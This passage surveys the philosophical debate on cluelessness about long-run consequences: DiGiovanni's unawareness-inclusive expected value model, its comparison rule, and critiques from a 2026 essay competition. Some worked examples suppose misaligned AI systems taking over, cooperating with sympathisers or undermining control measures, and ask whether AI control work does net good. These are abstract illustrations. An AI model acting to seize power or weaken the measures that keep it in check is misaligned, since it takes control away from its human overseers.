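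Greaves and MacAskill have a partial answer for readers who think the future might be bad. Some work on AI aims to improve a civilisation that will exist either way, so its value does not depend on whether survival is good. The critic replies that such work would almost certainly also change the chance of survival. Suppose a programme improves the expected quality of the future by 5 units and raises the chance of survival by one in a thousand. If the value of survival could be anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000, the second effect is worth between −10 and 10, so the programme's total value lies between −5 and 15. The critic has to show, for each programme, that the side effect is large enough to matter.

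### Historical examples and rules of thumb

Some people have deliberately influenced the distant future. Thucydides and Shakespeare wanted later generations to remember them, and the framers of the American constitution designed institutions that still exist. Forecasters have also had some success over long periods. For example, climate models from the early 1980s closely predicted later temperatures.

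These cases show that effects can last and that people can predict some of them. They do not show that anyone can predict whether an action will be good overall, which is what Lola needs to know. Franklin could be fairly confident that his money would grow without judging its effect on every later generation.

Tomasik's argument is more relevant because it concerns strategies for doing good. He imagines an effective altruist in 1800, who could not have foreseen computers or nuclear weapons. This person might still have guessed correctly that world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone were important. If promoting them was close to the best strategy in 1800, it may be among the best now.

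This applies Grant and Quiggin's method to rules of thumb and avoids valuing each surprise separately. But the record covers only about two centuries, and people disagree about what it shows. Peace and stable institutions also helped factory farming grow, which may have caused enough animal suffering to outweigh much of the benefit to people. Ambitious philosophical ideas inspired some destructive dictatorships. Even if the strategies have done more good than harm so far, the far future may depend on different things, such as the treatment of digital minds.

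The critic gives an example of evidence that would be strong enough, though nobody has found it. Suppose researchers discovered that civilisations likely to do more harm than good usually die out before they industrialise. If 90 per cent of beneficial civilisations and 10 per cent of harmful ones industrialised, someone who initially thought the two kinds equally common would give an industrial civilisation a 0.9 probability of being beneficial. Humanity's survival so far would then be a reason to protect humanity, even for someone who could not describe most of what lay ahead.

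## Unawareness-inclusive expected value and the case for suspending judgment

A policy-maker who can say only that the unforeseen effects of solar radiation management are worth between −100 and 50 cannot tell whether to go ahead. DiGiovanni argues that this is always the position of people who try to do good impartially, giving weight to everyone their actions affect, however distant in space or time. For any two actions they might compare, some reasonable estimates favour the first and others the second. He concludes that they should suspend judgement about which has the better consequences.

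### The argument in three premises

The argument first appeared in 2025 as a series of four posts. DiGiovanni (2026) restates it in *Cluelessness* with three premises, which he calls normative, conceptual and empirical.

Under the normative premise, to justify preferring action A to action B for its overall consequences, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up every possible consequence of both actions, would give A the higher expected value. She does not have to calculate anything herself, but if she relies on a good rule of thumb, she must be able to explain why it should track the consequences her idealised self would count.

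"Expect" here covers any rough weighing of reasons and does not require knowledge. If, for every x, a person's reasons for thinking the idealised value is x were exactly as strong as her reasons for thinking it is −x, she should expect it to be zero.

Under the conceptual premise, a person whose understanding of the consequences is coarse enough has no basis for expecting her idealised self to rank action A above, below or level with action B. She should not give each action a precise expected value or force a best guess about which value is higher.

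The empirical premise is that people's understanding is this coarse for any pair of actions, at least partly because of unawareness. It follows that nobody can justify preferring one action to another by comparing their impartial consequences.

People care about honesty and compassion as well as total consequences. Honesty and compassion can guide them even if they know nothing about those consequences, so DiGiovanni does not infer that nothing matters. Lola, the longtermist considering a donation to a geoengineering campaign, would still have a reason not to lie to the other donors, even though she would have no reason to think that the donation makes the whole future better or worse.

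### Why a coarse hypothesis has no definite value

An impartial altruist assigns value to complete possible worlds, because the value of a world depends on the welfare of everyone in it. If she could list all the worlds, uncertainty alone would not stop her from comparing actions. Suppose there are only two worlds, with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. If action B saves two more lives than action A in the first world, and A saves one more life than B in the second, then A saves 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 more lives in expectation.

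In practice she can list only hypotheses, such as "a misaligned superintelligence takes over", and each one covers an enormous number of worlds. Her values alone do not determine a number for a hypothesis, because any number she assigns also depends on a guess about which worlds the hypothesis contains and how likely each one is.

Coarse hypotheses are a problem for the impartial altruist because she cares about the details they leave out. They do no harm when a person cares only about coarse facts. For example, a die can come to rest in countless positions, but a gambler cares only which number is on top.

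Laurie Paul and John Quiggin call this condition coarse awareness. They distinguish it from restricted awareness, in which a person has no hypothesis that covers some possible world. A person overcomes coarse awareness through refinement and restricted awareness through expansion. DiGiovanni's model has to represent both.

### Building the model in four steps

DiGiovanni calls the model unawareness-inclusive expected value, or UEV. A person first lists the hypotheses she is aware of, which he calls her awareness set, and adds a catch-all for every world they do not cover. His example has three hypotheses: a misaligned superintelligence takes over, one aligned with relatively benevolent humans does, or one aligned with relatively malevolent humans does. The hypotheses must not overlap, or the person would count some worlds twice.

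The second step is to divide each hypothesis into fine-grainings, which are more specific versions of it. For example, the misaligned superintelligence might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans one per cent of the reachable universe. These versions are still coarse, since each covers many possible worlds.

In the third step, the person gives each fine-graining w a precise value v(w). She also adopts a set P of probability distributions over the fine-grainings of all the hypotheses, where the probabilities depend on the strategy s she follows. She uses a set because she can't say exactly how likely each fine-graining is. For instance, one distribution might give the paperclips a probability of 0.8 and the one per cent 0.2, while another gives them 0.2 and 0.8.

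The last step is to calculate the strategy's expected value under each distribution and collect the results:

EV_p(s) = Σ p(w | s) × v(w)

UEV(s) = {EV_p(s) : p is in P}.

For simplicity, suppose the two fates of the misaligned superintelligence are the only fine-grainings, worth 0 and 10. The first distribution gives the strategy an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the second gives it 0.8 × 10 = 8. Its UEV is therefore the set {2, 8}, or the interval from 2 to 8 if P also includes every distribution between these two.

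DiGiovanni holds that neither the person's evidence nor her principles of reasoning determine a single correct expected value for the strategy, so more thought would not find one within the interval from 2 to 8. He accepts that the precise numbers for the fine-grainings are arbitrary too, and he offers the model as the least bad way of formalising a vague state of mind.

### Comparing strategies under every distribution

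One strategy is better than another if and only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in P. If neither strategy is better and their expected values differ under at least one distribution in P, the two are incomparable.

Strategies must be compared under each distribution separately. Suppose one strategy has an expected value of 2 under the first distribution and 8 under the second, while another has expected values of 1 and 7. The intervals from 2 to 8 and from 1 to 7 overlap, yet the first strategy is better because its expected value is higher by 1 under both distributions. Comparing two strategies therefore requires knowing which expected values belong to the same distribution, in addition to the two UEVs.

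DiGiovanni models his rule on maximality, a decision rule for imprecise probabilities. Under maximality, a person may choose any option unless some other option has a higher expected value on every probability distribution in her set. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* describes the same test for when one option is better than another, and cites theorems that connect it to incomplete preferences, including one by Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni, who also helped develop reverse Bayesianism.

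Averaging the distributions would always produce a ranking, but the person would have to decide how much weight to give each one. DiGiovanni thinks this choice would be as arbitrary as choosing a single distribution at the start. An intuition that the higher values are more plausible counts as further evidence, but it may be too weak to settle the comparison.

The rule has some surprising results. The table gives the expected values of three options under two distributions, with invented numbers.

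| Option | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | −3 |

Although A is better than doing nothing and B is not, the two are incomparable, because B's expected value is 4 higher than A's under the first distribution and 4 lower under the second. Showing that a project does more good than inaction is therefore no reason to choose it over a project for which nobody can show this.

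A project can also lose its advantage over inaction by affecting what other people do. Suppose A makes someone else 30 percentage points less likely to carry out B. Under the first distribution, this lowers A's total by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, to −0.5. Under the second, it raises the total by 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, to 1.9. A is no longer better than doing nothing, even though the only harm it can do is to prevent B, which was not better than doing nothing either. Most large altruistic projects influence other people's plans, so this effect makes comparisons harder to justify in practice.

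### How people discover new considerations

So far, the model shows only how imprecision could prevent a comparison. DiGiovanni gives two reasons to think the imprecision is severe, and credits the main ideas to Jesse Clifton. The first reason concerns the catch-all.

Suppose someone campaigns for the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences. She then realizes that the campaign could help misaligned AI systems take power by making people sympathize with them. This gives her a new argument against the campaign, and perhaps also a reason to be more pessimistic about the arguments she hasn't thought of yet.

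To decide how much more pessimistic to be, she has to estimate how likely she was to make this discovery under different assumptions about the catch-all. Suppose she initially thought it equally likely that the remaining considerations are mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable. If she had a 0.6 chance of making the discovery in the unfavourable case and 0.3 in the favourable one, her probability for the unfavourable case rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If anxious people think of such objections almost as often in the favourable case, the chances might be 0.6 and 0.55, and her probability rises only to 0.52. She has no record of similar discoveries on which to base these estimates.

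The considerations people have thought of may also be a biased sample of those that exist. A bias towards action could make favourable ones easier to notice, while excessive caution could do the same for unfavourable ones. What people notice also depends on their interests, the conversations they happen to have and the opinions of a movement's founders.

Suppose the campaigner has thought of eight considerations in favour of her campaign and four against it, all equally important. The table shows how many of each kind she would have missed, depending on the proportion she noticed.

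| Share she has noticed | Favourable ones missing | Unfavourable ones missing | Balance of all considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of both kinds | 12 | 6 | 10 in favour |
| 40% of favourable, 10% of unfavourable | 12 | 36 | 20 against |
| 10% of favourable, 40% of unfavourable | 72 | 6 | 70 in favour |

Her list is the same in every row, so she cannot use it to tell which row she is in. The problem also affects Grant and Quiggin's method of learning from past surprises, because the surprises discovered so far may not be typical of those still hidden.

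This argument is stronger against precise estimates than against comparing options at all. The campaigner could test for some biases, for example by asking people with opposite sympathies to list considerations independently. If their lists agreed closely, the extreme rows would become less plausible. DiGiovanni would have to reply that people living on the same planet in the same century also share blind spots, which is likely but hard to measure.

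### Why a complete list does not remove the problem

One way to avoid the catch-all is to list categories that together cover every possible future, such as futures in which alignment succeeds and futures in which it fails. Dividing these categories further should then narrow the range of values within each one.

DiGiovanni replies that people can draw only a few such distinctions before the categories become unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 categories and twenty produce more than a million, each of which needs a probability and a value. People must also think of specific scenarios to judge a category's value, and they will overlook some, so every category needs its own catch-all.

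One of his categories for the digital minds campaign assumes that it is hard to tell whether an AI system has whatever is necessary for experience, that most people want strict control over AI systems but would change their minds if they saw them as persons, and that misaligned systems cooperate more with those who treat them well. In some futures that fit this description, the campaign prevents atrocities against digital minds and encourages cooperation. In others, it weakens the measures that keep dangerous systems under control. The three assumptions do not determine which effect is larger.

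De Canson showed that one can redescribe every expansion as a refinement by starting with a complete space of possibilities. DiGiovanni argues that this does not make the possibilities easier to evaluate, because it moves the difficulty from one large catch-all into many smaller ones.

### Outcome robustness and implementation robustness

Longtermists often deal with uncertainty by focusing on a disaster that would clearly be bad and looking for ways to make it less likely. DiGiovanni thinks this can fail at either of two points, and credits the distinction to Anni Leskelä.

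An intervention has outcome robustness if changing its target in the intended direction would do more good than harm. If the intervention is meant to stop AI systems from taking power from humans, its target is the chance of a takeover. Preventing a takeover is good overall only if humans would create better futures than the AI systems would. This may depend on how humans would use their power, or on how each kind of civilisation would treat others it met in space.

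An intervention has implementation robustness if it would move its target in the intended direction without side effects large enough to outweigh the benefit. Safety research might make AI companies complacent and so raise the risk of a takeover. Or it might lower that risk but make a war with new weapons more likely.

An intervention can fail even when the ranking of outcomes is certain. Suppose a future under benevolent humans is worth between 70 and 75, one under rogue AI between 40 and 65, and one under malevolent humans between 0 and 30. An intervention moves 10 percentage points of probability from rogue AI to benevolent humans and 1 point from rogue AI to malevolent humans. In the worst case, the change is worth

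0.10 × (70 − 65) + 0.01 × (0 − 65) = −0.15.

The intervention is worth 3.4 in the best case. It is ten times as likely to produce the best future as the worst one, but it is still incomparable with doing nothing.

### An AI safety intervention with four possible futures

DiGiovanni applies the model to work on AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from causing serious harm even if the systems have goals their developers did not intend. He assumes that civilisation may soon settle permanently into one of four states, and that the work matters mainly because it changes the probability of each. In the first three, a civilisation from Earth locks in its values and then colonises space. Those values come from rogue AI systems in the first state, relatively benevolent humans in the second and relatively malevolent humans in the third. The fourth state covers everything else, including human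 extinction.

If Δp(h) is the change the work makes to the probability of future h, and v(h) is the value of that future, the work is worth

Δp(rogue) × v(rogue) + Δp(benevolent) × v(benevolent) + Δp(malevolent) × v(malevolent) + Δp(other) × v(other).

DiGiovanni gives a range for each quantity.

| Future | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
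| Malevolent humans | Follows from the other three | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The four changes must add up to zero, because any probability one future loses goes to another. He therefore estimates three and calculates the fourth.

In one calculation, which uses numbers favourable to AI control, AI control work makes a rogue AI future 2 percentage points less likely, and half of that probability goes to the future with benevolent humans. The next table compares this with a second calculation that changes only the value of the benevolent future.

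| Future | Change in probability | Value, first case | Contribution | Value, second case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Other | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 | | −0.0122 |

The work does good in the first case and harm in the second, although it prevents rogue AI equally well in both. The total changes sign when the benevolent future is worth 1.42, about twice the value of the rogue one. The benevolent future has to be that much better because it gains only half of the probability that rogue AI loses. Most of the rest goes to other futures, which have a value of zero in this example.

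This pair of cases illustrates a failure of outcome robustness. DiGiovanni's other two pairs concern implementation. In the first, the work is worth +0.0005 if it lowers the chance of rogue AI by 0.5 percentage points, but −0.0045 if it raises that chance by the same amount and takes the probability from the other futures. In the second, the work lowers the chance of rogue AI by 0.2 percentage points in both cases. It is worth +0.0010 if all of that probability goes to benevolent humans, but −0.0003 if four fifths of it goes to other futures.

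DiGiovanni says he made up the exact numbers in these ranges, and that this is the point, because nobody has a reason to make the ranges narrower. The example therefore shows how an intervention can lack a definite sign if the ranges are reasonable, but it gives no evidence that they are. A reader confident that a benevolent human future is worth at least 1.5 would get a positive total with the other numbers from the first case, and nothing in the model counts against that confidence.

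He also treats the estimates as independent, so a high value for one can go with a low value for any other. If every combination counts, the work is worth anything from about −0.085 to 0.092. But these extremes require the chance of a malevolent human future to change by 4.6 percentage points, much more than the work is supposed to change the risk it targets. If that change is limited to half a point in either direction, the total lies between about −0.037 and 0.045, so its sign is still indeterminate. The conclusion therefore depends more on the width of the individual ranges than on the unlikely combinations.

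### What the model takes from earlier theories

The catch-all and the awareness set come from the theory of unawareness, where Steele and Stefánsson's policy-maker already had a list of known events ending in a catch-all column. UEV does not use reverse Bayesianism, which would not supply the missing numbers anyway. When the digital minds campaigner separates a new hypothesis from her catch-all, reverse Bayesianism does not determine whether the rest of the catch-all has become better or worse.

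The set of distributions and the comparison rule come from the theory of imprecise probabilities. Adopting them means giving up Karni and Vierø's assumption that an agent can rank all her options at every level of awareness. It also leaves DiGiovanni's altruist with less guidance than Armstrong's cautious agent, which can still choose when candidate rewards conflict by maximising the smallest of them.

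Philosophers had also argued for cluelessness about the far future without relying on unawareness. In 2016 Hilary Greaves described complex cluelessness, in which a person has some reasons to think one action's unforeseeable effects are systematically better than another's and other reasons to think they are systematically worse, and cannot tell how to weigh these reasons. Andreas Mogensen argued in 2020 that beliefs about the distant future should be so imprecise that nobody can say whether even an effective health charity does good overall.

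DiGiovanni adds an explanation of where much of this imprecision comes from. He uses fine-grainings to connect imprecise probabilities with coarse hypotheses, and biased sampling to explain why the catch-all is hard to estimate. Leskelä's distinction then helps identify which part of a particular plan is at fault. The mathematics is standard given the fine-grainings and the set of distributions, so the argument depends on which distributions belong in that set.

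### From wide ranges to no comparison

Greaves and MacAskill think reasonable estimates vary much less. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, they consider a pessimist who expects only 10¹⁴ future people and puts the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 0.001 per cent. The pessimist also thinks a billion dollars of careful spending would remove only 0.001 per cent of that chance. The spending would then save 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10,000 lives in expectation, or 0.001 lives per 100 dollars, which is fewer than the same money would save if spent on malaria bed nets.

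They consider this combination of beliefs unreasonable. They also doubt that any reasonable set of distributions would include one with a figure that low, but they are less sure of this than of the claim about a single precise estimate.

DiGiovanni answers that they greatly underestimate how easily an intervention can backfire. Even their pessimist thinks the spending helps a little. In the four-futures example, some distributions make safety work worse than doing nothing. If the set includes even one such distribution, safety work is no longer better than doing nothing, however many future people are at stake.

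Under this comparison rule, any single admitted distribution can prevent one strategy from ranking above another, so the dispute is about which distributions to admit. DiGiovanni treats strategies as incomparable unless someone can argue for tighter limits on the distributions. Greaves and MacAskill could reply that including a distribution also requires a reason, and that being hard to rule out is not one. For example, a person who cannot rule out that her umbrella attracts lightning does not have to suspend judgement about carrying it in the rain.

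DiGiovanni accepts that people can compare everyday actions, because they understand the mechanisms involved and have a long record of success in similar cases. Someone about to eat a sandwich knows enough about food, and has eaten enough sandwiches, to ignore the chance that an unknown mechanism will make this one fatal. In his view, impartial altruists lack both advantages, since they know little about superintelligence or the colonisation of space and have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions. He offers this ignorance and these reversals as positive reasons to admit distributions on both sides of zero.

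They are good reasons for wide ranges, but wide ranges do not always cross zero. He treats options as incomparable when the verdict changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in a coarse model. He concedes that the limits of the ranges are themselves somewhat arbitrary, but regards this as unavoidable vagueness, less objectionable than choosing one number without a reason. This defence works when an interval extends far on both sides of zero, since moving its ends slightly would not change the verdict. It works less well for the intervention worth between −0.15 and 3.4. If the value of a rogue AI future had an upper limit of 63 instead of 65, the worst case would be 0.10 × 7 − 0.01 × 63 = +0.07, and the intervention would be better than doing nothing. An arbitrary choice about the edge of a range would then decide the verdict, which is what he wanted to avoid.

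The conclusion also covers every pair of actions, which one example cannot establish. DiGiovanni expects the result to generalise because the same two problems, a poorly understood catch-all and coarse hypotheses, affect every attempt to improve the whole future. He invites readers to repeat the exercise with the intervention they favour. Some may find one whose range stays above zero, and he says he would welcome a more detailed model that allowed comparisons.

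Showing that consequences are hard to estimate therefore does not by itself show that no comparison is justified. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a reply to the argument, objects that cluelessness is a much stronger sceptical claim than the claim that consequences are hard to estimate, because it implies that nobody could realistically reach a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigated. DiGiovanni's premises concern what people can justify with their present understanding, so they leave open whether further investigation would help. But the premises also apply to the decision to investigate, since it too has unforeseen consequences.

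## Replies to the unawareness argument and decision rules proposed in response

In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, invited essays criticising DiGiovanni's argument. *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* asked entrants to dispute a premise, defend a counterargument or propose a constructive way out. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition received 76 essays. The judges, DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Andreas Mogensen, gave first place to Elliott Thornley and joint second place to Magnus Vinding and an author writing as "Impartial Partially". They withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had changed their minds significantly. All three judges had already published arguments for cluelessness, so their verdict was not independent.

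### Unawareness as limited computation

DiGiovanni's empirical premise is that people understand the consequences of their actions too coarsely to compare them. West (2026) argues in the shortlisted entry *Unawareness as a computational constraint* that much of this coarseness comes from not having had time to think. Suppose someone knows that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms per calorie. She may still not have noticed that a campaign against beef could therefore increase the time animals spend on factory farms. When somebody points this out, she gets the result of a calculation she had not done rather than a new fact about the world.

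West represents her opinion by a number v, her current estimate of how much better one action is than another. The estimate changes as she thinks, but she cannot predict in which direction, because if she could, she should change it now. Mathematicians call such a sequence of estimates a martingale. Let R be the expected square of the distance between her present estimate and the one she would reach by thinking forever. A standard result, Cantelli's inequality, then limits the probability that more thinking would reverse her ranking:

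P(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R).

If v is 4 and R is 16, the probability of a reversal is at most 0.5. If v stays at 4, the limit falls to 0.2 when R is 4 and to about 0.06 when R is 1. She can stop thinking when the limit is low enough for her purposes.

To estimate R, West assumes that people tend to think of the most important considerations first. The remaining changes are like a stick from which each new consideration breaks off a piece, so the pieces already broken off indicate how much is left. An unexpectedly large change raises the estimate of R. "Important" here means important according to the person's own model. Someone choosing between two research projects will think early about how useful the results would be, and much later about which project their friend Bob would find cooler. If Bob later becomes an influential politician, his opinion may turn out to have mattered most, but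 the person choosing had no reason to consider it sooner.

Chess programs already work somewhat like this. Stockfish, the leading one, searches for longer when its choice of best move keeps changing. In West's example, its choice changes at the 16th and 18th rounds of search, and it stops at the 20th because the same move has ranked first for three rounds. A commenter, Pedro Afonso, objected that such programs can evaluate positions well because their developers have trained them on huge numbers of games, and nobody has similar experience of the far future. West replied that the inequality holds for any distribution, but accepted that the estimate of R deserves some scepticism.

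West also makes two large concessions, that the limit may not be small and that a person's best guess may be bad if her information is bad. In West's experience, the most convincing cases of a reversed judgement came from missing facts, which the model does not cover. West leaves those to ordinary Bayesian reasoning, but DiGiovanni denies that such reasoning gives a single number for the far future. If the action's value is known only to lie between −5 and 15, there is no v to put into the formula. DiGiovanni did not discuss West's model when he answered several entries in September 2026, but he stressed that even someone who ignored every hypothesis she had not thought of would still have to evaluate the coarse ones she had thought of.

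### Where coarse understanding begins

Another shortlisted entry, Jim Buhler's short story *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), is about how much coarseness is too much. Its passengers travel towards a country where people's preferences between actions are no better justified than the opposite preferences. Each station represents a decision slightly harder than the last, and passengers try to get off just before the border. The table shows some of the stations for passengers who agree that human extinction would be bad.

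| Decision | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Whether to press a button that is certain to end humanity | None |
| Whether to stop a superintelligent AI from trying to kill everyone | A failed attempt might leave humanity better prepared |
| Whether to stop the United States from launching a nuclear first strike on Russia | Survivors might build a civilisation that is better at avoiding such wars |
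| Whether to persuade the US government to spend more on preventing nuclear proliferation | It might distract from AI risks or alarm rival countries |
| Whether to try to persuade the US government to take extinction risks from nuclear weapons more seriously | It might also make the United States readier to retaliate |

Only the last of these resembles a choice a reader might face. The button example refutes what Buhler calls unconditional cluelessness, the view that nobody could justify such a preference in any imaginable situation. DiGiovanni instead defends what Buhler calls expansive cluelessness, which covers nearly every decision that people alive today may face. He has said that people with much more evidence and better models of the cosmos could plausibly compare some actions.

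A reader objected that the button proves little because its description already includes its long-term effects. Buhler answered with the AI case, where the outcome is uncertain but stopping the AI still seems clearly better. If some uncertain cases allow a comparison, DiGiovanni needs a reason to think the border comes before every realistic one. Buhler does not offer a realistic case beyond it. The story's main character gets off early and cannot say exactly where the border is.

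In September, DiGiovanni said that everyday and impartial decisions differ in degree. In his view, two options become incomparable when the imprecision is large enough to make any ranking arbitrary. This reasonably answers the complaint that he has drawn no exact line, since many useful distinctions have vague boundaries. It gives less support to a claim about nearly all realistic decisions, because each one would have to be well past the boundary.

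Some entrants argued that forecasters predict world politics successfully even though every year is partly unprecedented, so people can also make best guesses about the far future. DiGiovanni's earlier essay *Should you go with your best guess?* discusses the forecasters' record. He thinks the record doesn't settle how precise beliefs should be even in politics, and that it is even less informative about unfamiliar subjects.

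### Objections to the comparison rule

In their winning essays, Thornley and Vinding accept that beliefs about the far future may be very imprecise and examine what follows. DiGiovanni's rule ranks one action above another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability distribution in the set that represents a person's beliefs. Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026) considers what happens when people can also choose at random. The numbers below are invented.

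| Option | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin to choose between A and B | 5 | 5 |

C is incomparable with A and with B, but the coin toss is better than C under both distributions. A person can therefore justify preferring the coin toss to C, which contradicts the conclusion that nobody can justify any such preference. Thornley suggests excluding options like C and choosing one that is uniquely best under at least one distribution, as A and B are.

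Clifton found the argument neat, but it did not change his overall view. An option that is best under one distribution may be terrible under another, so he considered being best under one to be weak support and would not let it override other moral considerations. He also doubted that people can identify options like C in practice. Thornley had proposed a test that compared an action with variants on either side of it, but conceded in the comments that the test does not work. The replacement test is whether ideal reflection could lead someone to judge the action the best available, which is much harder to answer.

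Vinding objects that a single probability distribution favouring the other option can abruptly turn a clear ranking into no ranking. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) proposes measuring how strongly the evidence favours an option. One formula divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges by the sum of half their widths. Suppose an intervention is worth between −0.15 and 3.4 and doing nothing is worth 0. The midpoint is 1.625 and half the width is 1.775, so the degree of justification is about 0.92. For an intervention worth between −12 and 18, it is 3/15 = 0.2. DiGiovanni's rule treats both interventions as incomparable with doing nothing.

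This stops a tiny change at the edge of a range from deciding the verdict, but the formula loses information that his rule keeps. Suppose one strategy is worth 2 under one distribution and 8 under another, while a second strategy is worth 1 and 7 under the same two distributions. The first is better by 1 under both, yet its degree is only 1/6. Clifton raised a related objection and suggested taking the midpoint of the differences instead, although this can produce circular rankings. He also thought the edges of people's ranges were too vague for the formula to give a definite degree. Mogensen questioned whether a degree can answer a yes-or-no question about which option to prefer.

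### Agents that learn by acting

One pragmatic reply is that people do better by acting on their best guesses about the far future, even though those guesses are unjustified. *The Learning Trap* (Pandori 2026) tests this with simulations. Dan Pandori chose the line of criticism, but Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the whole essay and the code. Pandori reproduced the results and endorsed the argument. The essay did not win a prize and is not among the entries selected for publication, which are listed in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026).

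In the main simulation, an agent makes 500 choices, each time picking one of ten interventions or a safe option worth 0. The program draws each intervention's true value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about half are harmful. Each time the agent tries an intervention, it observes the true value plus noise with standard deviation 2. The program repeats the whole process 300 times.

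One agent is an ordinary Bayesian with a single prior. Two others have a set of priors whose means range from −1.5 to 1.5. Of these two, the cautious one acts only if an intervention's lowest expected value is above 0, and the other picks at random among the options its beliefs do not rule out.

| Agent | Average total value |
|---|---|
| Single prior | about 661 |
| Set of priors, picks at random | about 670 |
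| Set of priors, cautious | 0 |

The cautious agent did not act in any of the 300 runs. Its ranges all started below zero, and they could narrow only if it tried something. The agent that picked at random did try interventions, and 20 trials of one, for example, would have narrowed its range of expected values from 3 to 0.5. On average, the random agent had fewer than two options left by the 100th choice and one by the end. Its small lead over the Bayesian was not statistically significant. Making the average intervention harmful and the noise larger did not change the pattern.

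A simpler simulation removes the feedback. The agent makes one choice between two actions with equal and opposite values, and its best guess is unrelated to the truth. Over 200,000 draws, acting on the guess averaged 0.001 (standard error 0.002), and so did tossing a coin. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases.

In the last model, an agent chooses between staying in a familiar field, worth 1 per period, and entering an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar field is worth 2 per period with probability p. Otherwise it causes a single loss of 50, after which the agent returns to the familiar field. One visit reveals which case is true. With 100 periods left, entering gains about 100 relative to staying if the field is good and loses about 51, including the lost period, if it is bad. Entering is therefore worthwhile if p is above about 51/151 = 0.34.

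| Periods remaining | Lowest p at which entering is better |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.09 |

An agent who can say only that p is between 0.15 and 0.9 should enter if it has 500 periods left, since entering is better at every value in the range. The essay concludes that people may be able to compare long-term policies even when they cannot compare single actions.

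DiGiovanni replied in July 2026 that he had never recommended inaction. He thinks impartial consequences favour no option, including doing nothing, but that other reasons can still guide people. He also objected that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all those that could reverse a judgement. Finally, nobody knows how many periods remain. If p is 0.15, entering gains about 32 with 500 periods left but loses about 28 with 100, so an agent unsure which is true cannot compare the two policies. Pandori answered that the disagreement is mainly about how much people can learn, and asked what evidence would ever persuade DiGiovanni that people can know the long-term effects of their actions.

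The simulations show that treating incomparability as a reason to do nothing can lead to much worse outcomes where feedback exists, but they show little about unawareness. The agents in the main simulation have a complete list of options and know what kind of quantity they are estimating. Even in the last model, the agent lacks only a precise probability, since it knows that the new field must be good or bad, how much each would be worth, and that one visit will reveal which it is.

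Toby Crisford's *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026), which the judges also shortlisted, considers a shorter pragmatic reply. If the unawareness argument is right, people have no good reason to choose one action over another, so they may as well assume it is wrong. This reply works only if nothing else could guide their choices. DiGiovanni answers that honesty and compassion could, in which case ignoring the argument may lead people to neglect better reasons for acting.

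### Other readings of impartiality

The normative premise requires a person to have some reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, who counted every possible consequence, would rank one action higher. An academic philosopher who entered the competition argued that impartiality does not have to mean counting every consequence. A judge is impartial if she is competent, diligent and free of bias, whether or not she considers every effect of her ruling. Impartiality could also mean that swapping who receives a benefit does not change the ranking. The entrant concluded that the premise lacks support because DiGiovanni has not shown that his more demanding reading is better than these.

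A person who ignores the distant future is not impartial by the second alternative's standard either. Suppose one action gives 10 units of welfare to somebody alive today and another gives 10 to somebody born in a thousand years. She prefers the first action, but her preference reverses if the two people swap places. She could apply the standard only to people alive today, but then she needs a reason for leaving out everyone else. The entrant suggests that a predictable restriction, such as a fixed time limit, need not be arbitrary. However, limits of 100 and 200 years are equally predictable and could favour different actions.

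James Aitchison's *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* (2026) rejects the idealised comparison as a starting point because it requires people to know more than they can and assumes a common scale for human happiness, fish pain and everything else that matters. Aitchison would begin with the reasons people can identify. Someone considering a £1,000 donation to an anti-malaria charity has a modest reason to keep the money and a strong reason to give it, because good evidence shows that such charities prevent children's deaths. She also has a possibly large but very uncertain reason against giving, because a child who survives may eat animals that suffer on factory farms. Aitchison accepts that she may be unable to reach an overall verdict, but thinks she still has the reason to give that comes from helping the child.

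DiGiovanni agrees that such reasons exist, and in September he clarified that he denies only that they favour one action on balance. He also rejected Aitchison's suggestion that his argument relies on the mere possibility of unknown harms. He claims instead that people have positive grounds to expect important considerations on both sides, with no clear way to balance them. The donor therefore still needs a rule for acting when only some of her reasons are clear.

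### Bracketing

Some such rule seems necessary, according to a judge quoted in the competition's announcement. Any plausible moral view implies that a person should, other things being equal, save two drowning children instead of one. But if she is clueless about the total consequences of each choice, she cannot justify even this by comparing those consequences.

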